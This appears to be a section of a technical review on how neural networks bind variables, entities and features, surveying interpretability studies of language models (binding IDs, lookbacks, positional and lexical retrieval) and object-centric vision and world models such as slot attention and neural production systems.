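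The delta-rule layers in Olmo Hybrid also replaced layers that could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. The comparison therefore shows that a compressed memory of the whole text can be more useful than an exact memory of its recent part. It doesn't show that fast weights can replace full attention, because both models kept full attention in the remaining quarter of their layers.

State tracking also seems unlikely to explain why hybrids do better. Limiting write strengths to 1 ruined the networks' ability to track swaps, but it barely affected language modelling, where the billion-parameter hybrid scored 0.667 with the limit and 0.669 without it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear all keep the limit, so their delta-rule layers can overwrite a variable but can't perform the swap that gives Olmo Hybrid its advantage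 on code.

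## How trained language models keep track of bindings

The main tool for finding out how a trained network produces an answer is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. For example, a transformer might read the program `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, followed by a question about z, and answer 8. A researcher also runs it on a counterfactual input, the same program with 3 in place of 8, and saves every internal state. The researcher then runs the original program again, but replaces the state at one position and layer with the saved one. If the answer changes to 3, that state was carrying the value. If it stays 8, the network either held the value elsewhere or had already copied it onward. Repeating the swap at every position and layer traces the value's route. Unlike a classifier that reads the value from a state, a successful swap shows that the information can affect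 the answer, not just that it is present.

### Following chains of assignments

Wu and colleagues used these swaps on the small transformer that learned a shortcut before it learned to follow chains of assignments. The network has 37.8 million parameters, in 12 layers with 8 heads each. Its training set contained 450,000 programs of 17 lines, each with 16 assignments and a question. While the network relied on the shortcut, its accuracy was about 56% overall, above 90% when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. Training runs from six random starting points all went through the same three phases of guessing, using the shortcut and following chains.

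In the trained network, the value usually moves forward along the chain. In the example, the value 8 moves to the b in `q = b`, then to the q in `z = q`, and then to the question. Head 5 in layer 6 does most of the first step. One head in each of layers 7, 8 and 9 handles the second and third steps, and three heads in layer 11 carry the value to the final position. The head in layer 8 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the network seems to represent values similarly at both steps.

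Wu and colleagues also trained classifiers to read all the variables' values from the state at the end of each line. The best classifier got 31% of assigned values right and the complete set right only 9% of the time. The researchers suggest that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the question comes last and information flows only from left to right, so the state at `q = b` can't depend on which variable the question asks about. The network probably resolves the distractor chains too, and stores their values at separate positions instead of in one vector.

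The final network still uses the line-1 shortcut. When the number is on line 1, the earliest layers send it straight to the final position, and the chain-following heads override it when that number is the wrong answer.

The final accuracy of over 99.9% was measured on programs generated the same way as the training programs, so it isn't strong evidence of systematicity. In a more informative test, a network trained without 10% of the combinations of variables and numbers did about as well as the original. In another, the original network also handled programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was not on line 1. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, because the shortcut was tuned to the training length.

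The network was also accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the number was not on the first two lines, although no training chain had more than four. The route described above can't fully explain this, because a 12-layer network that advanced one step per layer would run out of layers. The network may skip several links at once or use further shortcuts.

### Applying a rule to variables

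In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a network that has to compute with the values it looks up. They trained a two-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer, on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with sums taken modulo 59.

The network copies and then matches, as an induction head does. In the first layer, the position of each assigned number copies the variable before it, so the position of 17 also holds b. The final position copies the variables in the sum. In the second layer, the final position matches its copy of b with the one at the position of 17 and retrieves 17. A feed-forward layer then adds the numbers.

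This last layer receives almost the same input for "b + 19" as for "17 + 19". Exoo and colleagues tested the layer on its own with all pairs of numbers, and it got 99.94% of the sums right. One copy of the rule therefore works for any filler, as the second premise of the argument for dynamic binding requires.

During training, Exoo and colleagues kept some variables out of the first or second place in the sum and left out about 30% of number pairs in every form. The network learned to add numbers first. Variable lookup emerged suddenly after about 5,300 training steps, and a later phase corrected lookups for variables in unfamiliar places. The final network scored 99.6% on variables in new places and 99.4% on new pairs. This is good evidence that it can handle new combinations, but every variable and number in them was familiar. The network also needed enough variety in training, including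 at least a quarter of all number pairs.

### Binding IDs

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, where nobody has arranged the bindings for study. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA models short texts about where people live, for example with Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that a model gives the two members of a pair a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. For pair number k, the states at the person e and the country a are roughly

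f(e) + b(k) and g(a) + c(k)

where f(e) and g(a) represent the words, and the vectors b(k) and c(k) are the tags. To find where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's. This is the shared identifier described earlier.

This formula adds the tag to the filler, whereas the tensor product fits to language models multiply them. The tags work because each word keeps its own vector. Adding up all four states would lose the bindings, as in the superposition problem.

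To test the formula, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between first-pair and second-pair states over 500 samples, which left mostly the difference between the tags. They then used this difference to swap the tags. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter model's answers still matched the original text.

| Tags exchanged | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
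| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| The people's | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the bindings, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs, tags taken from sentences about favourite foods gave an accuracy of 0.80 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for tags from the capitals task itself and 0.33 for guessing. Weighted sums of tags often worked as tags too, but the model confused pairs whose tags were too similar.

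Feng and Steinhardt found an exception to the use of binding IDs in a multiple-choice task where the text defined the labels, such as "A: Negative", before the question. The model they tested on this task stored each label and its option together at the end of the option. Copying the state from those last tokens was enough to change which label went with which option.

### Order in the list

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied what the tags contain. Each of their texts listed seven boxes and the object in each, beginning, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the model's internal states for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2, one direction corresponded to a box's place in the list.

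Moving the state for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about what was in the box. One step changed "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". A third step gave "map" again, and a fourth skipped to the fifth item, so the steps didn't line up exactly with the items. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, not a single point.

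This may be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that bindings don't depend on position, although the two seem to conflict. A word's place in a list is different from its position in the text. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler words at the beginning, which move every later word without changing the order of the list. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the two people's position codes, the answers barely changed. However, a model can compute that Bob is second and store this in Bob's state, where a later change to the position codes won't erase it. A binding ID may therefore be independent of position once formed, but still contain information about order.

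### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses this information about order. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. To answer, the model needs two lookbacks, each matching a pointer with an address.

The model first marks each character and container as first or second, and copies these marks to the drink's position. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model matches their marks with those stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink". The second lookback uses this to retrieve the word "coffee".

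The best evidence for the second lookback comes from a counterfactual story that puts Carla first and changes her drink to tea. The researchers copied the state at the final position from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea", so the state already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A copied word could not have produced this result, so the state apparently meant "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

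All 80 test cases showed this pattern, but the researchers had selected stories that the model answered correctly. With only two drinks, the swap also can't distinguish "the first drink" from "the other drink".

These stories bind each container to its drink only once. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied texts in which bindings change. They found a small set of attention heads that passes on binding information and uses the updated binding when the model is asked about the entity. In Gemma models, the binding information was clear in both query and key vectors, while in Llama models it was mainly in the key vectors.

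### Three ways to retrieve an answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether order still explains retrieval in longer lists, with up to 20 groups of items. The example below shows their design with two short texts, each listing what four people love.

| | Original | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
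| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the state at the final position of the counterfactual into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. If the model uses a positional mechanism, this state encodes "the second pair" and the answer becomes "jam". If the mechanism is lexical, the state encodes "whatever Ann loves" and the answer becomes "ale". If it is reflexive, the state points directly to "pie" and the answer becomes "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

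In all nine models tested, the positional mechanism was strongest for the first and last groups in the list. For the middle groups in Gemma 2, it explained only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the one it indicated, so the model seems to represent positions in the middle of the list only roughly.

The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, matter more there, and their balance depends on the answer's position in its group. The lexical mechanism contributes more when the answer comes last, as in "What does Ann love?", and the reflexive mechanism when it comes first, as in "Who loves pie?", because the model can't copy "pie" backwards to the position of "Ann".

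The answer "pie" could also mean that the copied state already contained the word itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a counterfactual whose answer was "cod", a word absent from the original input. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied the state from one layer later. The state at the earlier layer therefore seems to hold a pointer, which cannot retrieve a word that the original input does not contain.

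They combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives group i the score

w_pos·N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex·[i = l] + w_ref·[i = r]

where p, l and r are the groups indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ of the curve depends on p, and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on l and r.

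For Gemma 2 on one task, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 is a perfect match. A purely positional account that always picks group p scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. Replacing that single choice with a bell curve raised the positional account's score to between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the item asked for, so its low score came partly from assuming that models track an item's position exactly.

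Filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

### Differences between models

The balance also depends on the architecture. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compared 13 models that use it the same way in every layer with nine hybrids that vary or omit it in some layers. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 uniform models but in none of the hybrids. It accounted for 65% of classified answers in the largest Qwen2.5 model but only 22% in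 the smallest Gemma 4.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared networks with 665 million parameters that differed only in how they handled attention and position. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce positional retrieval. Also removing position encoding from the remaining layers cut the ratio of positional to other retrieval from 0.30 to 0.14. This version was better at finding several relevant items in a long text but worse at choosing between similar ones, which fits the earlier point that attention confuses similar keys.

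Training data can have a similar effect. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text mainly retrieved by position, while those also trained on images mainly matched content, even when answering questions about text.

### Entities and relations in a grid

Most of these experiments test one relation at a time. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts that give several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose come from and where they live.

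| | Comes from | Lives in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

Researchers have proposed that a model stores each fact in a cell with two coordinates, one for the order in which the entity was introduced and one for the order in which the relation was introduced. They used a regression method to find directions that predicted both coordinates from the model's states at the city names. In the middle layers of Llama 3, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and plotting the states along two of them produced a grid.

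The questions had the form "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?". "Perm" indicates the second column and "Jose" the second row, so the answer is Berlin. Shifting the state at the example city along the relation direction made the answer from the next column more likely. Disturbing the cities' states along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

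The coordinates reflect meaning as well as row and column numbers, because relations with similar meanings were close together in the grid. The grid also shifted between topics, so a projection fitted to texts about one topic often predicted the coordinates poorly for another until the researchers corrected for the average shift in the states. But they calculated this shift separately for each cell, which guaranteed some of the improvement.

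Dai and colleagues chose this indirect question because a direct one, such as "Where does Jose live now?", would let the model answer by matching words in the text. Their results, which come from synthetic texts, show that a model can use the grid, but not how often it does so for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that other mechanisms may contribute and that they haven't found out how the model builds the grid.

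### How the accounts fit together

| Account | Size of the texts | What connects the items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding IDs | 2 or 3 pairs | a shared tag |
| Ordering subspace | 7 pairs | place in the list |
| Lookbacks | 2 characters, each with a container and a drink | place in the list, used as pointer and address |
| Mixed mechanisms | up to 20 groups | place in the list, the paired word or a direct pointer |
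| Cells | several entities and relations | places of the entity and the relation |

Several of these accounts are compatible. The ordering subspace account describes what a binding ID contains, and the lookback account describes how a model uses it. If a text has only one relation, the grid has a single column and only the entity's place in the list distinguishes one cell from another, so the ordering account can be seen as a special case of the cell account. The positional mechanism in the mixed account is the same one that the lookback account describes.

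The main conflict is about whether order is enough to track bindings. In Feng and Steinhardt's theory, a state contributes only the word itself and its tag to the answer. The lexical mechanism contradicts this, because it requires the state at "ale" to contain "Ann" as well. Different list lengths may explain the disagreement. In a list of two, every pair is either first or last, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the positional mechanism most reliable in those positions. The multiple-choice exception also fits the mixed account better, because the model stored both members of the pair together.

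The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained from scratch seems to copy the number itself along the chain, whereas Llama 3 carried a pointer to the drink until late in its layers. Copying the number may have been easy to learn because there were only ten possible values.

### What interventions can show

A swap that produces the predicted answer shows that the changed state can affect the output in that way. The evidence is stronger when neither input would normally give that answer, as with "beer" in the lookback experiment. But a swap can rule out another explanation only if that explanation predicts a different answer for the inputs used. The positional account passed tests with two or three pairs, and its limits became clear only with longer lists and better-designed counterfactuals.

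Another risk of changing only part of a state is that the change can produce the expected answer through a pathway the network never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a network where this happens. As a numerical example, suppose three units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect and the second is always 0, so the output is x.

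Let x be 1 in the original and 5 in the counterfactual, giving the states (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). Replacing the first two units with their counterfactual values gives (5,0,1), and the output stays 1. But replacing only the component along the direction (1,1,0) adds 2 to each of these units, giving (3,2,1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction normally carried x.

This can happen in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a case in which changing one direction in a feed-forward layer reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while swapping the layer's whole output slightly increased it. The paper also notes the counterargument that such effects can still be meaningful.

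The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction for its effect on the answer. Prakash and colleagues chose some of their directions this way, but they got the same results when they swapped whole states. The danger is smaller for Feng and Steinhardt's averages, because a unit that is always 0 contributes nothing to the average difference between two states. In both of their studies, Dai and colleagues chose directions that predict order or account for much of the variation, which also reduces the risk. However, they scaled some of their edits by an adjustable factor, so the edited states may be unlike any that occur naturally.

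Interventions also create conflicts that ordinary text doesn't contain. Position in the list, the paired word and the direct pointer all indicate the same answer in an unmodified run. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of the mechanisms agree, the model chose the item they indicated almost every time. How often a mechanism determines the answer in a conflict therefore doesn't measure how much the model depends on it for ordinary text, where another mechanism might give the right answer if the first one failed.

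## Binding features to objects in vision and world models

In the language model experiments, the words were already separate when the network began to bind them. But in a picture of a red square and a blue triangle, the network has to find the square before it can bind "red" to it. It also has to find the square without being given the number of objects in the picture.

Many vision networks use slots to bind features to objects. A slot is a vector reserved for one entity, and all slots share the same format. If one slot holds everything about the square and another everything about the triangle, the superposition problem doesn't arise, because the network never adds the two together.

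### Slot attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced what is now the usual way to fill slots. An image network first turns the picture into one feature vector per location, including a code for the position. The slots start as random vectors drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. Each round of slot attention has four steps.

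1. Every location produces a key and a value vector, and every slot produces a query.
2. The network scores each slot at each location with a scaled dot product, then applies softmax over the slots, so that the weights at each location add up to 1.
3. Each slot computes an average of the value vectors, in which the locations where it has the most weight count most.
4. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, uses this average to update the slot.

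The second step is the unusual one. In a language model, softmax runs over the items being read, so two queries can both put nearly all their weight on the same item. In slot attention, one slot can gain weight at a location only if another loses it. (Park and colleagues' iterative decomposition makes roles and fillers compete for words in the same way.)

For example, suppose a picture has two red locations, (1,0), and two blue ones, (0,1). Slot A starts at (0.6,0.4) and slot B at (0.4,0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, these vectors serve as queries, keys and values, the dot products are multiplied by 5, and the weighted average replaces the old slot. At a red location, A scores 3 and B scores 2, so A gets a weight of 0.73. At a blue location, A gets 0.27.

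| | Slot A | Slot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Round 1 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Round 2 | (0.91, 0.09) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Round 3 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) |

A small initial difference grows into an almost complete split. If both slots had started at (0.5,0.5), they would have received the same weight everywhere and stayed identical, so they need random starting values. Because all slots share the same parameters and starting distribution, any slot can hold any object, and a user can add slots after training.

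Locatello and colleagues trained the network without labels. A decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask marking the pixels that slot accounts for, and the network combines these to reconstruct the original image. The table shows, in percent, how well the masks matched the true objects, using the same grouping measure as for the phase-based networks. IODINE and MONet are earlier networks that also find objects without labels.

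| Network | CLEVR, up to 6 objects | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Ordinary layers in place of slot attention | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

All three datasets contain simple computer-generated shapes. The Tetrominoes score for slot attention leaves out one of five training runs, in which the network cut the pictures into stripes.

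To test generalisation, Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on pictures of up to six objects, then gave it 11 slots and pictures of up to ten. It still grouped the pixels well, and running more than the three rounds used in training improved the grouping further, especially in pictures with more objects. A version trained to list each object's properties became gradually less accurate as the number of objects rose above six.

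Locatello and colleagues expected slot attention to have trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures, which fits its score of only 62.4 on the textured scenes of CLEVRTex. For real images, *QASA* (2026) describes DINOSAUR, a successor that reconstructs the features of a pretrained vision network instead of the pixels. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reviews other successors that extend slots to video. In *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) still found that the slots in methods of this kind contain little high-level meaning and that the image network has to stay fixed while the slots are trained.

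### Recurrent independent mechanisms

A world model predicts how a situation will change. To do this, it needs a list of objects, rules (such as what happens when two balls collide), and a way to choose which objects each rule applies to.

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) divides a recurrent network into modules, each with its own state and weights. At every step, each module uses a query to attend to the input and an extra, empty entry. The modules that put the least weight on the empty entry, for example four out of six, become active. They update their states and read from the other modules through attention, while inactive modules keep their states. Each attention head acts as a typed argument, an idea that Goyal and Bengio later developed.

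The table shows two tests under conditions that differed from training. In the first, the networks had to repeat a short sequence after 200 blank steps. They had trained with only 50, and all of them were perfect at that length. In the second, they classified handwritten digits, reading them one pixel at a time, at higher resolutions than the 14 × 14 pixels used in training.

| Network | Copying error | 16 × 16 (%) | 19 × 19 (%) | 24 × 24 (%) |
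| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six modules, four active | 0.00 | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | – | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| LSTM | 3.56 | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The network clearly outperformed the others at the higher resolutions with four active modules, but did no better than them with five. Modularity may also contribute less to the copying result than it seems to. A version with a single module and no competition had an error of 0.2, far below the LSTM's. Unlike an LSTM, a module can read its own state through attention.

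Goyal and colleagues also trained the network to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested it with six to eight. It predicted the motion better than an LSTM, and doubling the LSTM's size made little difference to the gap. To see whether modules specialised in particular balls, they let each module see only one horizontal strip of the image. Early in training, the active modules matched the balls' locations, but the match weakened as the predictions improved. Goyal and colleagues think this is because predictable motion needs less constant attention.

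The design also conflicts with the second premise of the argument for dynamic binding, that a rule carries over to a new entity only if the same parameters apply to it. Each module has its own weights, so what one module learns about a collision isn't available to the others.

### Neural Production Systems

*Neural Production Systems* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) separated the rules from the entities. Production systems were AI programs, common in the 1980s, that consisted of "if condition, then action" rules. In the neural version, slots hold the objects, and any existing method can fill the slots. Each rule has a learned vector that serves as its condition and a small network that computes its effect.

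1. A's slot sends a query to the rule vectors, and the best match, perhaps a collision rule, wins.
2. A's slot sends a second query to all the slots and selects B.
3. The rule's network takes both slots as input and computes a change, which the system adds to A's slot.

B changes only if a separate update selects it. Both selections are hard choices, so the rule never receives a mixture of two balls. Training still works because it calculates the gradients as if each choice had been soft. However, the second query depends only on A, so a different rule for A would use the same query to find a partner, whereas each function in a programming language specifies its own arguments.

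Didolkar and colleagues built two versions. The sequential one updates a single slot at a time and can repeat this several times per video frame. In the parallel one, all slots select rules at the same time, and a slot can select a null rule that changes nothing. They trained both versions on four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight. The scores measure how well the predicted masks match the balls, where 1 is perfect.

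| Network | 4 balls | 6 to 8 balls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCOFF, an earlier network | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| SCOFF with slot-attention-style competition | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| The same with parallel rules | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| The same with sequential rules | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Sequential rules gave the best results, but the score still fell by more than half when there were more balls. On four balls, almost all the improvement over SCOFF came from competition between slots. The figures are averages of only two training runs.

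Parallel rules were better than sequential ones at predicting how stacks of three objects fall. When Didolkar and colleagues extended the predictions from the 15 steps used in training to 30, the error was 5.41 with parallel rules and 5.80 with sequential ones. It was 6.38 for RPIN, a network that computes the interactions between all pairs of objects. At 15 steps, parallel rules and RPIN were almost equal (1.250 and 1.254). Objects in a stack touch all the time, while balls rarely collide. Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to know in advance how often objects interact in an environment to choose the right version.

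They also checked whether the rules corresponded to anything recognisable. In a task with four operations on images of digits, the system used a different rule for each operation in all 20,000 cases, although the input named the operation. In a task with pairs of coordinates, the system had to infer the operation, but it had access to the correct answer while selecting a rule. Given five rules for four operations, it used its main rule for the two kinds of addition only 70% and 66% of the time.

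### Binding actions to objects

An agent's actions also need to be bound to objects, since a robot that picks up one block usually leaves the others where they are. Biza, Platt and colleagues (2022), in *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models*, turned the action into a query and each slot into a key. With soft attention, every slot receives the action scaled by that slot's attention weight. With hard attention, one slot receives the whole action and the others receive zeros. During training, the hard-attention network averages the error over every possible choice of slot, weighted by probability, and afterwards it uses the most probable slot.

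In two of the environments, an action moves one of five objects on a grid. Earlier work gave the network the index of the object that moved, but Biza and colleagues gave it only the object's position and the direction of movement. The table shows how often the predicted state was closer to the true state than to any alternative.

| Environment | Steps ahead | No binding (%) | Soft (%) | Hard (%) |
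| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat shapes | 1 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 98.7 |
| Flat shapes | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 93.4 |
| Cubes | 10 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 |
| Pong | 10 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Space Invaders | 10 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Hard attention seems to have helped the network find the objects. Without it, the slots for the flat shapes were perfectly correlated, so they all held the same information; hard attention reduced the correlation to 0.08. The assumption that each action moves exactly one object favored representing the objects separately.

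In the two Atari games, the player controls only a paddle or a spaceship, so actions provide no such reason to separate the other objects. The slots stayed highly correlated, and neither kind of binding helped consistently.

Soft attention was useful for a simulated robot arm, because placing one cube on a tower can shift the cubes below. Biza and colleagues trained the model on building a tower of four cubes and tested it on walls, stairs and other arrangements. Soft attention improved its predictions when the part of the model that handles interactions had one or two layers, but not when it had three or four, perhaps because a larger model can learn which cubes an action affects without soft attention.

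### General attention over learned objects

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) uses much less special machinery. MONet, trained without labels, divides each video frame into objects. A standard transformer, with no explicit rules or all-or-nothing choices, then attends to the objects from all the frames together with the words of a question. MONet sometimes moves an object to a different slot from one frame to the next, so the transformer can't rely on slot numbers to track it. The researchers also train the transformer to reconstruct objects they have hidden from it.

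The Aloe system was tested on CLEVRER, a set of videos of colliding objects paired with four kinds of question. Two other systems, NS-DR and DCL, pass the output of neural networks to a symbolic program that has the task's logic built in.

| System | What happened? | Why? | What next? | What if? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCL | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
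| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| Aloe with ordinary layers instead of attention | 45.4 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 9.9 |
| Aloe with grid features instead of objects | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Aloe with attention within frames, then between frames | 80.6 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 55.1 |

Aloe beat the specialised systems on every kind of question, with the largest margin on counterfactual ones, such as what would happen without the cylinder. Unlike NS-DR and DCL, it didn't need example programs to learn how to interpret questions. The last three rows show that both attention and object representations were necessary. The version that attended to whole frames could retrieve a cube's past only as part of a vector that also described everything else in the frame.

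The same design also worked on two other tasks. In ACRE, a machine lights up when certain objects are on it, and the system has to infer which ones from six pictures. On a version of the test that changes how often the machine lights up in those pictures, Aloe scored 93.9%, compared with 67.4% for the best earlier system, a hybrid with symbolic reasoning. Aloe was ahead on questions where another object could explain the light (94.5% against 16.1%), but behind on questions that required combining indirect evidence (71.2% against 88.4%). On the still-camera version of CATER, which requires tracking an object that others may cover, Aloe roughly matched a network designed for tracking (74.0% against 74.8%).

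These results weaken the case for built-in rules and hard selection, at least for answering questions, because general attention did very well once it was given objects. They don't show that Aloe would beat Neural Production Systems, because the two were tested on different tasks, and Aloe's tasks were all synthetic. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which describes a newer object-based world model, still uses Aloe on top of slots to answer CLEVRER questions.

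### Binding without slots

Most large vision models have no slots. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and gives each patch a vector. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) found that a classifier could tell from two patches' vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. The classifier worked especially well on vectors from DINOv2, a model pretrained on unlabeled images. The paper suggests that vision models may not need slots, but it doesn't establish that the models use this information in other tasks.

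*I Walk the Line*, an April 2026 study, examined whether such models might use the continuity of an object's outline as a cue. Each picture contained two identical blobs, so colour and shape couldn't separate them. The researchers trained classifiers on intact blobs, then tested them on blobs with rotated or shuffled patches. Accuracy was usually higher on intact blobs, which suggests that the models use continuity. But accuracy on the scrambled blobs was still far above the 50% expected by chance, so the models must also use other cues, such as how close the patches are.

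The researchers also found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues across the boundary. Disabling the five most sensitive heads generally reduced the classifiers' accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The heads therefore help create the same-object information, though the experiment didn't test whether the models need it for anything else.

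This information is also mostly local. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that two patches of the same object are less likely to register as belonging together the further apart they are. The signal was weaker for large objects, and less reliable at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Two patches of a long train might therefore fail to match, while patches from two adjacent dogs might match by mistake. A slot has no such distance limit because it collects features from the whole picture.

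Knowing which patches belong together is also different from knowing which features do. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a measure of the second kind of knowledge in June:

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

O lists which of the possible objects are present, Z is the model's internal representation, and H is uncertainty in bits. If a picture is equally likely to contain a red square and a blue triangle or a red triangle and a blue square, H(O) is 1 bit. If Z is the sum of the four features, it is (1,1,1,1) in both cases, so the uncertainty remains 1 bit and Z contains no binding information. If Z distinguishes the two pictures, it contains 1 bit of binding information.

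Huang and colleagues estimated H(O | Z) by training classifiers, or probes, to predict from the representation which objects were present. Each picture contained 18 non-overlapping objects, each in one of eight colours and one of eight shapes, and H(O) was 39.9 bits. The table shows the share of binding information that different probes recovered from DINOv2. The last column excludes information that follows from knowing which colours and shapes are present.

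| Source | Probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | Attention | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe weighs each component of the vector separately, while a quadratic one also multiplies pairs of components. The large difference in their results suggests that the summary token stores colour and shape in combination. A quadratic probe built from one part per colour and one part per shape did almost as well, leaving 24.4 bits of uncertainty instead of 22.0. The code for a red square therefore seems to share parts with the codes for other red things and other squares, as it would in a tensor product representation.

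The high score for the patches is harder to interpret. The probe has its own attention step, which almost always put the most weight on the patch containing the object. Since the objects didn't overlap, "red" and "square" may have ended up in that patch's vector only because they were in the same place. Overlap made binding harder in another test, which used the summary token and an average of the patches. As the researchers lowered the camera so that objects hid one another more, the share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Huang and colleagues caution that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

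### Mixed-up features in crowded scenes

People make binding errors when they see a picture only briefly, such as reporting a blue circle after seeing a red circle and a blue square. The psychologist Anne Treisman explained these errors by proposing that people bind features by attending to one location at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that models which process images and text together lack this step because they process all image patches in parallel, and may therefore make similar errors.

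Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a vision-language model's descriptions became steadily less accurate as more objects in the scene shared features. In another experiment, a model described a cell of a visual puzzle as a triangle with an X inside, mistakenly combining the contents of two neighbouring cells. Giving the model each cell as a separate picture greatly reduced such errors.

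One explanation is that vision-language models refer to objects by location. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that these models bind features through spatial indices, which don't depend on what the object is, much like the binding IDs in language models. They traced binding errors to failures of these indices. A second explanation, compatible with the first, is that attention in general can confuse similar keys. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that overlap between the vectors for different concepts accounts for systematic errors in searching for an object and in estimating the similarity of colours.

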